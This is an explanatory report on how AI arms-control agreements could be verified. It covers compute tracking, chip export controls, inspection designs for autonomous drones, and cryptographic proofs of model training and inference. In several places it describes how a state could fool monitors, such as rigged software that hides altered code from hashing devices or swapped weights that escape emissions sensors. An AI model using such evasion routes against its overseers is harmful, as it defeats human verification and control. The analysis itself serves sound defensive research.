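Governments could also start tracking computing power at home, without a treaty. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed that governments set up permanent teams to measure AI research and its effects.

Most of what they wanted governments to measure, such as bias in facial recognition systems and progress on standard research tests, had nothing to do with chips. Compute was one of several inputs to track, along with data, funding and skilled people, but they singled it out as a source of early warning. They wrote that a language model's potential for benefit or harm depends directly on the computing power used to develop it, so a government that knew where developers were using large amounts of it could tell who was likely to build the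 most capable systems.

Whittlestone and Clark deliberately proposed mild methods. Analysts would estimate a project's computing use and cost from published research papers, and examine products that any customer could buy. Whittlestone and Clark said governments should not seek privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property.

A government would learn little from this about a developer who wanted to hide. A secret project publishes no papers, and the auditor in the example found the 500 extra chips only because the laboratory let her in. Still, with such a team, a state would have people who understood the technology before it had to negotiate inspections, and an estimate of normal activity to compare with another state's declaration.

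### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023) reported that it acted without the support of any other country, called the move a risky gamble, and urged officials to align the controls with other producer countries. The rules went further than Khan had recommended by restricting the most powerful AI chips even for ordinary commercial buyers.

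Officials deciding which chips to restrict had to account for differences in number formats. Their rule multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. The rule restricted only chips that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, since large training runs depend on many chips working together.

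Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the rule. The United States tightened the rule a year later. A treaty that defined restricted chips by their technical features would invite similar redesigns. The United States could change its regulations alone, but treaty members would have to agree on each correction.

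The controls tested whether a government could restrict AI hardware at all, but not whether compliance with an agreement could be verified, because China had made no agreement and the United States had no right to inspect Chinese data centres.

### How the objections have fared

Hwang's worry that better methods would reduce the need for chips has proved partly right. If efficiency doubled every year, after three years a laboratory could train the model in the example on 125 chips instead of 1,000. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said its V3 model performed about as well as leading American ones. It reported that the model's final training run in late 2024 took about two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, another design made to comply with the 2022 rule. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it understates the computing DeepSeek needed, but 2,048 chips are far fewer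 than the 10,000 Baker assumed for a violation.

Counting is still useful, because developers with more chips can use the same improvements to train even better models. A limit on computing power can keep a violator behind the leaders for a while, although the parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

The objection that AI chips have mostly civilian uses is still fully valid. Khan's plan to block only dangerous uses depended on knowing what Chinese buyers did with their chips after delivery, which nothing about the chips themselves shows. Supporters of compute governance have responded by focusing on very large projects, which few civilians undertake. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that small-scale uses probably need other approaches, and that careless controls on computing could threaten privacy.

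Chips that countries already own are also a problem, because export controls affect only new sales, and a treaty organisation that began counting at the factories would miss every chip sold before it started. CSET's figures suggest that the problem should shrink with time, as old chips become too expensive to run. But CSET was describing developers who compete on cost, and a state might be willing to pay ten times as much for a secret military project, as states have done for nuclear weapons. Governments still lack a full record of existing chips. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* urged them to make developers report their stockpiles of hardware.

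Smuggling has also turned out to be a weakness. American prosecutors have charged several groups with sending restricted AI chips to China, often through companies in other countries. These cases include only the smugglers who were caught, so they are a poor guide to the total amount of smuggling. AI chips are small and valuable, and a buyer who wants 2,000 can order them through 20 companies that each ask for 100. An exporter who checks only the first customer may never learn where the chips went. Inspectors with a list of serial numbers could ask each company to show them its chips, but they would need the right to enter every country along the route.

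## The 2021 CSET study of AI arms control verification

Chip counts can show how much AI a country could train, but not whether a particular drone can fire by itself. Mittelsteadt, an AI policy fellow who also lectured at Syracuse University's law school, returned to weapons in *AI Verification*, published in February 2021. He asked whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI and, if so, which of its functions that AI could control. He did not cover other possible rules, such as requirements to test AI thoroughly or demonstrate that it is safe.

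The question about functions is more useful because a treaty might let AI steer a drone or manage its fuel but require people to decide whether to fire. Inspectors would then only need to find out whether any AI could access the weapons. They could do this before an attack, whereas Gubrud and Altmann's recorders could provide evidence only afterward.

Mittelsteadt described his study as "a list of possibilities, not answers". He assumed that a state with enough money and determination could get around any of his mechanisms. He hoped they would make cheating more expensive and expose it in time for others to respond.

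### Why inspectors seemed to need everything

He named three obstacles to inspecting military AI: complexity, invisibility and secrecy. Weapons run on long programs, and machine learning adds parts that nobody can read. A running AI program leaves no mark on the outside of a machine, and there is no standard set of ingredients for AI that inspectors could look for instead. States and companies also guard their algorithms, and often have reasons not to admit even which systems use AI. (In a footnote he refers readers to an Appendix A for more on these difficulties, but the 28-page study has no appendix.)

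He thought the obstacles looked insurmountable largely because experts treated a weapon as a single unit. A program that controls the weapons might be hidden in any part of a drone, so inspectors seem to need access to all of it. States are unlikely to agree to that, and even if they did, the inspectors would face more code than they could understand.

He replied that a drone consists of many subsystems, such as sensors, navigation, communications, targeting and firing, and an operating system that coordinates them. Only some of the subsystems contain AI. He compared this to an iPhone, which contains Siri, an AI assistant, but also a simple flashlight application. Apple would be far more willing to let an inspector read the flashlight's code than the whole phone's.

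An iPhone can also flash its light to announce a call, without anyone opening the flashlight application. An inspector who had read only that application's code would know one way to turn on the light, but not whether there were others. An inspector checking a drone has to rule out any way of firing its weapons other than the one in the code she has read.

### Open zones, closed zones and checkpoints

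Mittelsteadt proposed dividing each weapon into two kinds of zone. Inspectors could examine the code or hardware of a "verification zone", which would contain any function that AI must not control. A "quarantine zone" would be closed to them and could hold the operating system and other secrets. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI.

Under this assumption, the owner has to show that the closed parts cannot give forbidden orders, and inspectors never have to find the AI. The assumption is strict enough that a drone with an old-fashioned autopilot and no AI would fail the inspection if its closed operating system could fire the weapons.

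Engineers can physically separate the zones with an air gap, meaning that no wire or radio link connects them. Where the zones have to communicate, a "verification checkpoint" between them would accept only certain instructions from certain sources. Every instruction to the weapons would pass through the checkpoint, so inspectors could concentrate on one fairly short program.

A checkpoint could also accept some instructions from AI and refuse others. For example, it might let a navigation program send target coordinates but block any order to fire. Mittelsteadt called this a "centaur checkpoint".

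### Tracing an order to fire

The study's main example is an inspector who wants to verify that a drone cannot use force without a human decision. She examines the subsystem that releases the weapons and traces where its instructions come from. She can rule out AI control if every instruction comes from an open zone, which contains no AI, but not if any can come from a quarantine zone.

Suppose the drone dates from before the treaty. The operator presses a button, the ground station sends an encrypted message, and the drone's radio passes it to the operating system, which activates the weapons controller. Although a person ordered this attack, the drone fails verification because the order reached the weapons controller from a closed operating system, which might deliver an identical order from the drone's targeting program.

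Mittelsteadt mentions authentication as a way for checkpoints to recognise permitted sources, and leaves the design to engineers. One possible design uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The key is stored in the firing control at the operator's console. The signature on each order to fire covers the target's coordinates and a serial number. The drone's radio and operating system can stay closed because they carry the signed order but cannot forge one.

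The inspector then considers every way an order might reach the weapons:

| Possible source of the order | What the checkpoint does | What the inspector has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The operator presses the firing control | Accepts the signed order | The control produces a signature only when someone presses it |
| The targeting program orders an attack | Rejects the order, which has no valid signature | The checkpoint makes no exceptions, for example for testing |
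| The targeting program sends coordinates | Passes them on | Coordinates alone cannot release a weapon |
| The operating system repeats yesterday's signed order | Rejects the used serial number | The checkpoint still remembers used numbers after a restart |
| A program at the ground station obtains a signature | Accepts the order | No program can use the key |
| The operating system sends a signal along a second wire | Nothing, because the signal bypasses it | No second wire exists |

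As the fifth row shows, AI at the ground station can fire the drone's weapons with a valid order if software there can use the key. Inspectors would therefore have to continue the trace beyond the drone, which would require access to part of the ground station.

The last row requires a search of the drone's wiring. This is easier than reading all its software, but inspectors must still show that something is absent. The checkpoint should also have its own processor, although Mittelsteadt suggests that software alone could separate the zones. An operating system normally controls the memory of every program it runs, so if the checkpoint were one of those programs, a closed operating system could rewrite it after the inspector left.

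If the design is sound and the inspector has found every path to the weapons, she can conclude that an order to fire must start at a control meant for a person, but not that the person made a real decision. The 2013 proposal has the same limitation.

### Redesigning weapons that already exist

Mittelsteadt accepted that most current weapons would need substantial changes. Their subsystems are closely connected, and sending every instruction through one checkpoint could slow them down. Opening part of a weapon to inspectors could also help hackers. Digital signatures limit this risk, because an enemy who has read the checkpoint's code still can't forge an order without the key. However, any programming mistakes would be easier to find.

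He also assumed that states would keep secret technology out of the open zones and look for military advantages elsewhere. This assumption seems plausible for weapons controllers, which do a simple job, but less plausible for targeting systems if a treaty required states to open those systems too.

He cited the United States' effort to destroy its chemical weapons as evidence that states can make slow and difficult technical changes. He wrote that the country signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and aimed to finish by 2023. It actually signed the convention on 13 January 1993 and ratified it on 25 April 1997, according to the OPCW (2018). The United States met its goal by destroying its last declared chemical munition on 7 July 2023, as the OPCW (2023) confirmed.

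Treaty members accepted slow progress in this example. The United States first had ten years to destroy its chemical weapons stockpile and then received two five-year extensions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. A similar delay would be harder to tolerate for drones. Inspectors could watch a declared chemical stockpile shrink, and destroyed shells could not be used again. Drones without checkpoints would remain in service, unverifiable, until their owners replaced them. Even a drone with a checkpoint would need another inspection after any update that affected the checkpoint.

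Mittelsteadt wanted engineers from several countries to develop the designs together, so that states would trust the results. Political obstacles remained in 2025, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons "faces severe political challenges", but that the prospects were better for data centres.

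### Looking for AI chips

States that refused to show any software could let inspectors look for AI chips instead. If the subsystem that releases the weapons has no AI chip and no connection to one elsewhere, it is probably not under AI control. Mittelsteadt thought this would be less intrusive than reading code, because an inspector learns little about a chip's design by looking at it. He recommended it mainly as a first check to identify weapons that need closer inspection.

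The method assumes that military AI needs special chips, that inspectors can recognise them, and that weapons without AI usually lack them. Mittelsteadt discussed the first two assumptions. He conceded that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone, but argued that large drones have to react quickly and that an army would not put a slow chip in a weapon worth millions of dollars. He added that an autonomous weapon too slow to be dangerous might not concern regulators much.

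That last point has held up poorly. Russia and Ukraine have fielded cheap drones in very large numbers, and a slow computer can guide a drone toward a parked lorry.

### The forecast that 70 per cent of chips would be specialised

Mittelsteadt argued that AI chips would become a clear sign of AI, citing a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey. As he described it, application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one kind of task, would make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems within five years.

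The original forecast, in McKinsey's *Artificial intelligence hardware*, was narrower. McKinsey expected ASICs to have about 70 per cent of the market for inference on "edge" devices, such as cars, by 2025, and graphics processors to have 20 per cent. For inference in data centres, it expected ordinary processors to keep 50 per cent of demand and ASICs to reach 40 per cent. Mittelsteadt used the edge figure, which is the relevant one for drones, but applied it to AI systems in general. Market share also differs from share of devices, because one expensive chip can bring in as much money as many cheap ones.

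Nobody seems to have published a 2025 count using the same categories, so it is unclear whether the forecast came true. There are some signs of a shift toward specialised chips. *Generative AI and custom silicon*, by the technology company HCLTech, reports a projection that cloud providers' shipments of custom ASICs will grow by 44.6 per cent in 2026, nearly three times as fast as shipments of graphics processors. But those chips go into data centres, and HCLTech sells services to chip makers.

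If the forecast had come true, inspections would also have become harder, because the presence of AI hardware proves less as more devices contain it. Apple has put AI circuits into its phones' main chips since 2017, so the phone that runs Mittelsteadt's harmless flashlight application contains AI hardware too. An inspector who opened the phone would not find a separate AI chip, because those circuits are on the same piece of silicon as the ordinary processor. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Key Trends Shaping the Semiconductor Industry in 2026* includes a prediction that most AI inference will run on edge devices by 2027. The alliance is a trade group with an interest in such devices, but if the prediction is right, the problem will get worse.

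Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drones break a treaty by letting AI fire their weapons, and 99 of those 100 contain AI hardware. The value of finding such hardware depends on the other 900:

| Lawful drones with AI hardware | Chance that a drone with AI hardware breaks the treaty | Chance that a drone without it breaks the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 180 of 900 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 810 of 900 | 11% | 1.1% |

In the second row, finding AI hardware hardly changes the probability that a drone breaks the treaty, which was 10 per cent before the inspection. Finding none is still informative, but only 91 of the 1,000 drones would pass the check.

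The check is still useful for a single subsystem. A weapons controller needs to do little more than verify a signature and close a switch, so an AI chip inside it would be suspicious even if every drone had one in its camera.

### Hashing the approved code

A state could change the checkpoint's software as soon as the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt therefore suggested that they record a hash of the approved code, either for the whole weapon or for the verification zone alone, and compare it with a new hash at the next inspection. Gubrud and Altmann had wanted to hash the records of attacks, whereas he would hash the weapon's software. He also imagined a "hashing device" on the weapon that would compute the hash from time to time and broadcast it to an observer. (A military drone that broadcast during a mission would help an enemy find it, so the device would probably have to store its results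 and send them later.)

A matching hash shows only that the code hasn't changed since the inspectors first examined it. If they missed a hidden function on that first visit, the hash will still match on every later visit, and each match may add to their false confidence that the code is acceptable.

The comparison also works only if the device hashes the code that actually runs. A rigged operating system could run a different program and give the device a stored copy of the approved one to hash. To prevent this, the device would need access to the weapon's memory that the operating system could not control.

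Hashing all the code would cause frequent alarms, because armed forces regularly improve their software. A model that keeps learning during use would also change its own weights, and therefore its hash, without an update. Hashing only the verification zone would avoid most of these alarms. The owner could improve the navigation program every week, and inspectors would have to return only when the weapons controller or its checkpoint changed.

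Mittelsteadt also considered whether a state could write a forbidden program with the same hash as the permitted one. The danger is greatest if the state prepares both programs in advance, shows inspectors the permitted one and installs the other later. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a function that the US government had once recommended.

He thought such an attack on the best functions might take decades, which greatly understates their strength. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash by trial and error takes about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts, so a computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years. A mathematical discovery could weaken SHA-256, as happened with SHA-1, but a cheat would find it much easier to give the device the wrong file.

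### Scrambling the code

Mittelsteadt also suggested obfuscation, rewriting a program so that people cannot understand it but computers can still run it. Inspectors could keep an obfuscated copy of a drone's software and compare it with the software they found on the next visit. This would avoid the small risk that two programs share a hash.

The technique was not ready. Mittelsteadt cited an estimate by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that someone could crack the best existing obfuscation with about a day's work. DARPA was trying to develop something much stronger.

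Even perfect obfuscation would reveal more than a hash, because the inspectors would have a working program. Mittelsteadt acknowledged that people could use scrambled code to learn what a system does and find its weaknesses. For a targeting program, those weaknesses would include the types of camouflage it fails to detect. Using obfuscation instead of hashes to compare two versions of a program therefore removes a negligible risk but adds the serious risk that inspectors could discover such weaknesses.

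Scrambled code has the same main limit as a hash. Inspectors can tell that the program has not changed, but because they cannot understand it, they cannot tell whether it was lawful to begin with.

### Monitoring a processor's emissions

The last mechanism would monitor the weapon while it operates. Electronic devices give off weak radio waves when they process code, which Mittelsteadt calls Van Eck radiation. Spies have long tried to intercept these waves to learn what a computer is doing. Mittelsteadt proposed attaching a sensor to the weapon after an inspection and training it to recognise the weapon's usual radiation patterns. If an unfamiliar pattern appeared, the sensor would alert the inspectors, who could examine the weapon again.

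Mittelsteadt did not think that inspectors could use emissions to identify AI. A computer runs several programs at once, so their signals overlap, and each type of processor has its own machine code. He saw this limitation as an advantage, because the sensor could detect a change without revealing the software.

As evidence, he reported that research funded by DARPA had detected malware "more than 99 percent of the time", and he concluded that similar monitoring could detect violations beyond a reasonable doubt. The research was by Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019), in *IDEA*. (The lead author is Haider Khan, not the Saif Khan who mapped the chip industry.) Their method has five steps:

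1. Run a trusted program on a clean device with many different inputs, and record the radio signal near the processor's clock frequency.
2. Cut the recording into short, overlapping pieces, called words, and store them in a dictionary. On one test board each word lasted 5 microseconds, or about 250 ticks of the processor's clock.
3. Record the signal from the device under suspicion, and replace each piece with the most similar word in the dictionary.
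4. Square the difference between the real signal and this reconstruction, then average it over a stretch eight times as long as a word, typically 40 microseconds on the same board.
5. Report an intrusion if the average exceeds a set threshold.

The method requires no examples of malware because it flags anything sufficiently unlike the trusted program. An arms inspector would need such a method because she could not know in advance what a forbidden update would look like.

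### What the experiment found

The team tested three small devices. The main tests used a circuit board with a simple processor, which ran three short programs, each with and without malicious code. Some of the malware sent floods of messages or encrypted data. The rest made small changes to the program, such as making a word search leave out words with certain initials. These changes are the closest equivalent to secretly altering a weapon's firing rule.

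| Program | Clean runs | Infected runs | Infected runs with small code changes | AUC for small code changes | False alarms needed to catch all of these changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print Tokens | 495 | 142 | 8 | 0.997 | Up to 1% |
| Replace | 553 | 138 | 5 | 0.995 | Up to 1% |
| Schedule | 537 | 144 | 9 | 0.977 | Up to 12% |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen infected run is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. The abstract reports an AUC above 99.5 per cent, which is probably where Mittelsteadt's figure comes from, but an AUC is not the share of attacks detected. Khan and colleagues caught every attack in some tests, but for the small changes to Schedule they could do so only by accepting false alarms in up to 12 per cent of clean runs. The three programs had a combined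 total of only 22 runs with small changes.

False alarms matter more in a fleet than in a laboratory. If 500 drones each fly once a day and 1 per cent of lawful flights cause an alarm, inspectors have five drones to re-examine every day, or 60 if the rate is 12 per cent.

Another set of tests used an Arduino Uno, a cheap hobbyist board, to control a medical syringe pump, the temperature of a soldering iron and a robotic arm. The method caught all 25 attacks on each system, even though the malicious code took up less than 0.01 per cent of the running time, and raised no false alarms in 25 clean runs. But a method that misses 11 per cent of attacks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching 25 out of 25.

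The third device ran Linux, a full operating system. The team struggled to create malware small enough for a demanding test, so they inserted pieces of another program's signal into the recordings. Insertions had to be about 800 instructions long to be detected reliably, compared with about 200 on the simple board, because the operating system's own activity made the signal less regular.

Accuracy fell only slightly at distances up to three metres, but noise reduced it more. The AUC for Replace was 0.996 when the signal was 100 times as powerful as the added noise, 0.95 at ten times, and 0.67 at about three times. On a drone, noise could come from the motors, radios and perhaps a radar, as well as from enemy jamming.

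### From circuit boards to drones

Military drones differ from these boards in ways the experiment did not test. Khan and colleagues left processors with several cores to future research, but AI chips do thousands of calculations in parallel. They also acknowledged that the dictionary could become too large for bigger programs. A program that makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row can take 1,048,576 different paths. A lawful path that never came up during training, perhaps a drone's emergency landing, may cause a false alarm.

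Later research did not quickly close the gap. *Detecting Code Injections in Noisy Environments Through EM Signal Analysis and SVD Denoising* (2022) used another Arduino board, which imitated a water tank's controller, and added artificial noise. Mittelsteadt listed problems engineers would have to study, including changes in a chip's emissions as it wears out and interference from power lines and radar jamming.

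He may also have underestimated how much a sensor could reveal. Khan and colleagues note that attackers have used the same kind of emissions to steal cryptographic keys. A state would hardly let a rival attach a sensor to its drones if the sensor could pick up the key to their communications. The sensor might report only whether the pattern is familiar, but then both sides would have to trust a sealed box, the same problem as with the red and green lights for inspecting warheads.

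Monitoring emissions has one important advantage over hashing. If the code already contained a forbidden mode when inspectors approved it, the hash will always match. A sensor trained without examples of that mode could still detect it the first time it ran. This might not happen until a war had begun, but inspectors would at least have evidence that the drone had done something new.

The method is probably weakest at detecting a change in what an AI model has learned, which is stored in its weights. A model usually performs the same multiplications in the same order whatever its weights are. If a state replaced the weights of a model that recognises tanks with those of one that recognises people, the processor would carry out nearly the same instructions, and the sensor might not detect the change. A hash would reveal it if the inspectors had hashed the weights too.

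## Proving how a model was trained or run, 2017 to 2022

A hash can show that a drone still holds an approved program, but not what a data centre has computed. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to know whether the data centre's chips did the calculation that a laboratory declared, and no other. The simplest way to check a declared calculation is to repeat it, but inspectors would then need about as much computing power as the laboratory.

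Computer scientists looked for less demanding methods because companies had begun to sell the use of AI models over the internet, and customers could not tell whether they were getting the model they paid for. Most of this research therefore deals with a customer who distrusts a company. An arms inspector has a harder job, because the host may be a state with a lot to hide and may refuse to show her the model.

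### A proof for a cloud customer

Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, imagined a customer who knows a neural network's weights but lacks the computing power to run it, and so pays a cloud company to do it. A "lazy" company might save money by running a smaller network, or malware might change the answers.

The company proves its answers with the sum-check protocol, which works because the network's calculations can be written as very long sums of a polynomial's values. In a tiny example, the polynomial is g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, and x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the company claims that they add up to 9.

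1. The company adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a formula, h(x) = 7x + 1. The customer checks that h(0) + h(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The customer picks a random number, say 5, and calculates h(5) = 36.
3. The company sends the formula for g(5, y), which is 16y + 10. The customer checks that y = 0 and y = 1 give 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The customer picks another random number, say 4. The formula gives 74, and she works out g(5, 4) from the original polynomial to confirm it.

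If the company had claimed a total of 10, it would have needed a false formula in the first step, such as 8x + 1. At x = 5 this gives 41 instead of 36, so the company would have to defend another false number in the next step, and the customer would probably discover the deception when she calculated the last value herself. The protocol saves her no work with two variables, but with 30 variables the sum has about a billion terms and the protocol takes only 30 rounds.

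Ghodsi and colleagues tested networks with three and four layers. The largest recognised speech sounds and had about 12 million weights. The customer could check the proof 8 to 82 times faster than they could run that network, and producing the proof added about 5 per cent to the company's computing time. The chance of missing a wrong answer was less than one in a billion.

The 5 per cent is misleadingly low because it is measured against a version of the network that uses only whole numbers, which is slower than ordinary execution. The method also handles only addition and multiplication, so the networks had to use squaring instead of ReLU, a more common step that turns negative numbers into zero. An arms inspector would have a bigger problem, because she would need the model's weights to check the proof.

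### Trusting a chip instead of a proof

Another approach is to run the model in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. An outsider can check what is running there through remote attestation, which typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When a program is loaded into the enclave, the chip computes the program's hash.
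3. The chip signs the hash with its secret key.
4. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with that of the approved program.

The chip itself identifies the program, so it would be harder to deceive inspectors with a rigged operating system than under Mittelsteadt's plan to hash a weapon's software.

Brundage and colleagues gave an example of the cost in 2020. Training ResNet-32, a network that recognises images, took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data in an enclave and 12.3 minutes without one, a difference of about 5 per cent. The finished model was right 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent. (An enclave should not change the arithmetic, so the lower accuracy probably came from some other privacy protection in the test.)

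But both figures are for ordinary processors. Brundage and colleagues warned that specialised AI chips, which developers increasingly used for their largest models, did not have enclaves. Manufacturers would have to pay for new security features with each chip design, and some designs might need something other than an enclave. Brundage and colleagues wanted industry and academia to develop these features. They thought a guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip would be especially promising, as it would make copying much harder.

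This gap has since narrowed. In 2022 Nvidia announced the H100, its first AI chip with built-in support for this kind of protected computing.

Rival states might also not trust attestation. Ghodsi and colleagues objected that the customer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody can tamper with the hardware. If an American company made the chips, China might suspect that the US government had the keys, and the United States would have to worry about Chinese engineers opening the chips in their own data centres. Researchers had already broken some enclaves by 2020. Brundage and colleagues still thought enclaves valuable because an attacker would need "relatively extreme measures", but a state is much more likely than a cloud company to take them.

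### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Enclaves were also slow. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) estimated that an unprotected graphics processor ran neural networks at least 50 times as fast as an Intel enclave, which had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. The paper again considered a customer using a cloud company's server, but this customer trusted no part of the server except its enclave.

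In their system, the enclave has the graphics processor do the heavy work of multiplying matrices, then checks the answers. The enclave itself does the remaining steps, which make up only about 1.5 per cent of the computation in VGG16, an image-recognition network.

The check dates from 1977 and is named after its inventor, Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the enclave needs the product of two matrices, *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The graphics processor returns a matrix *C* with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50.

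1. The enclave picks two random numbers, say *s* = (3, 2), which the graphics processor does not know.
2. It multiplies *B* by *s* and gets (5×3 + 6×2, 7×3 + 8×2) = (27, 37).
3. It multiplies *A* by that result and gets (1×27 + 2×37, 3×27 + 4×37) = (101, 229).
4. It multiplies *C* by *s* and gets (19×3 + 22×2, 43×3 + 51×2) = (101, 231).
5. Since 229 and 231 differ, *C* must be wrong.

A correct product always passes, but a wrong one can pass by luck. The wrong product in this example would have passed if the second random number had been 0, because the wrong entry would then have made no difference. If the enclave chooses each number from a million possibilities, the chance of missing an error is at most one in a million, and a second check reduces it to at most one in a trillion. Tramèr and Boneh used two checks of about this strength for each layer. For a network with 50 layers, the chance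 of accepting a wrong result was less than one in 22 billion.

For large matrices, the check takes less computation because it never multiplies two matrices together. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, *n* for each of the *n*² entries in the result. The check instead multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers three times, which takes *n*² multiplications each time, or 3*n*² in total. For 2,000-by-2,000 matrices, that is 12 million multiplications instead of 8 billion, though for two-by-two matrices the check takes more work, 12 multiplications instead of 8.

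The enclave can also hide the customer's data from the graphics processor. Suppose the secret number is 7 and must be multiplied by a weight of 3. The enclave adds a random 100 and sends the processor 107. The processor returns 321, and the enclave subtracts 300 (100 times 3, which it worked out in advance) to get 21.

VGG16, which has about 138 million weights, ran up to 20 times as fast with this system as in the enclave alone. MobileNet, a much smaller network designed for phones, ran 3.6 to 6.4 times as fast. Hiding the data as well reduced the overall gains to between 4 and 11 times. Even the best result was at least 2.5 times slower than an unprotected graphics processor. But Tramèr and Boneh estimated that SafetyNets was at least 200 times slower than the enclave, which would make it at least 10,000 times slower than the unprotected processor.

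Slalom suits an inspection better than SafetyNets because the customer does not need to see the weights. If the host owns the model and the server, an inspector could learn that a particular model gave a particular answer, and little else. However, Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. Their fastest version calculates part of each check in advance, which works only while the weights stay the same, and training changes them at every step. The check also requires rounding the weights to whole numbers, which is harder during training.

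### Proofs that keep the model secret

Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the weights without relying on a manufacturer's chip. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) presents one for image-recognition networks, designed so that users could confirm that a prediction came from a genuine and accurate model. The researchers tested it on a version of VGG16 for very small pictures, with about 15 million weights. The model's owner needed 88.3 seconds to prove one prediction, and the user could check the proof in about 0.06 seconds.

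In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) extended zero-knowledge proofs of inference to images of realistic size. They considered a customer who buys predictions and fears that the seller is lazy, dishonest or careless. They also considered a judge who orders a company to hand over every document that a certain model flags.

They turned the network into a large grid of numbers that must satisfy fixed equations. For example, a row holding *a*, *b* and *c* might have to satisfy *a* × *b* − *c* = 0. Steps such as ReLU are awkward to write as equations, so the proof shows instead that each input and output appear together in a table of permitted pairs. They tested three versions of MobileNet on a large rented server:

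| Picture size in pixels | Right answer among the model's top five | Time to prove one prediction | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 × 96 | 59.1% | 163 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 224 × 224 | 75.7% | 1,531 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| 192 × 192 | 79.2% | 2,458 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

(The third version takes smaller pictures as input than the second but is a larger network.) A phone can run any of these networks in well under a second, so proving a prediction took hundreds or thousands of times as long as making it.

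These times also leave out the commitment to the weights, which an inspector would need to be sure that every proof was about the same model. Adding the commitment roughly doubled the work.

Kang and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier systems and relied on published figures. They estimated that zkCNN would take at least 1,597 seconds on their smallest network. This estimate looks doubtful, because zkCNN took only 88.3 seconds on a network that needs much more arithmetic.

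Their proofs do have a practical advantage for a treaty with many members. Each is a single file of less than 8 kilobytes that anyone can check later without the owner's help, whereas SafetyNets requires the company and the customer to exchange messages.

A customer can check a company's answers by demanding proofs of a random sample. The two sides first record hashes of all the inputs and answers, and the customer then chooses which answers the company must prove. Kang and colleagues calculated that 72 proofs, costing about $12 in total, would give 95 per cent confidence that the company had falsified no more than 5 per cent of its answers. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 366 proofs and cost about $61. Inspectors could use the same method to check a model's declared use, provided that the host recorded every use.

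### Repeating selected parts of a training run

Training takes far more computing than a single prediction, so proving every step of it was out of reach for large models. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed keeping a detailed record of the training and repeating only parts of it as a check. They meant this to help a developer who accuses someone of stealing a model convince a court that the developer trained it. They also meant it for developers who pay strangers to do some of the training and want to check that the work was done properly.

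The procedure has these steps:

1. The developer records the starting weights and how they were chosen.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. The record also lists which examples the model saw at each step, the settings, and hashes of the examples.
3. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it or has it time-stamped.
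4. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random in the way the developer claims. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own record.
5. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the intervals in which the weights changed most.
6. The verifier loads the weights from the start of such an interval and repeats the training steps with the same examples and settings.
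7. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the next saved copy and accepts them if the difference is below an agreed limit.

The limit is necessary because repeating the same training steps rarely gives exactly the same weights. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the small differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured this with ResNet-20, a small network trained for 78,000 steps on 50,000 pictures. When they repeated the entire run with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, the difference between the new and original weights was about 96 per cent of the difference between two separately trained models. When they repeated one step at a time, it was about 0.1 per cent.

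The verifier therefore has to restart from saved weights often enough to keep the differences small, but each saved copy takes up storage. Jia and colleagues found that saving once per pass through the data, which many developers already do, was enough for their networks. A large language model would need much more storage. If each copy of GPT-3's 175 billion weights takes 350 gigabytes, 1,000 copies take 350 terabytes.

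Checking can also expose much of the training data. Suppose the developer saves the model's weights ten times per pass through the data, and the verifier reruns one of the ten intervals in each pass. The verifier repeats only a tenth of the training, but has a 1 − 0.9<sup>*E*</sup> chance of seeing any particular example over *E* passes. ResNet-20 was trained for 200 passes, so the verifier would see practically all of the data. With a language model trained for only one pass, the verifier would see about a tenth. In both cases the verifier would also receive the saved weights, which a state would be very unlikely to give to a rival's inspectors.

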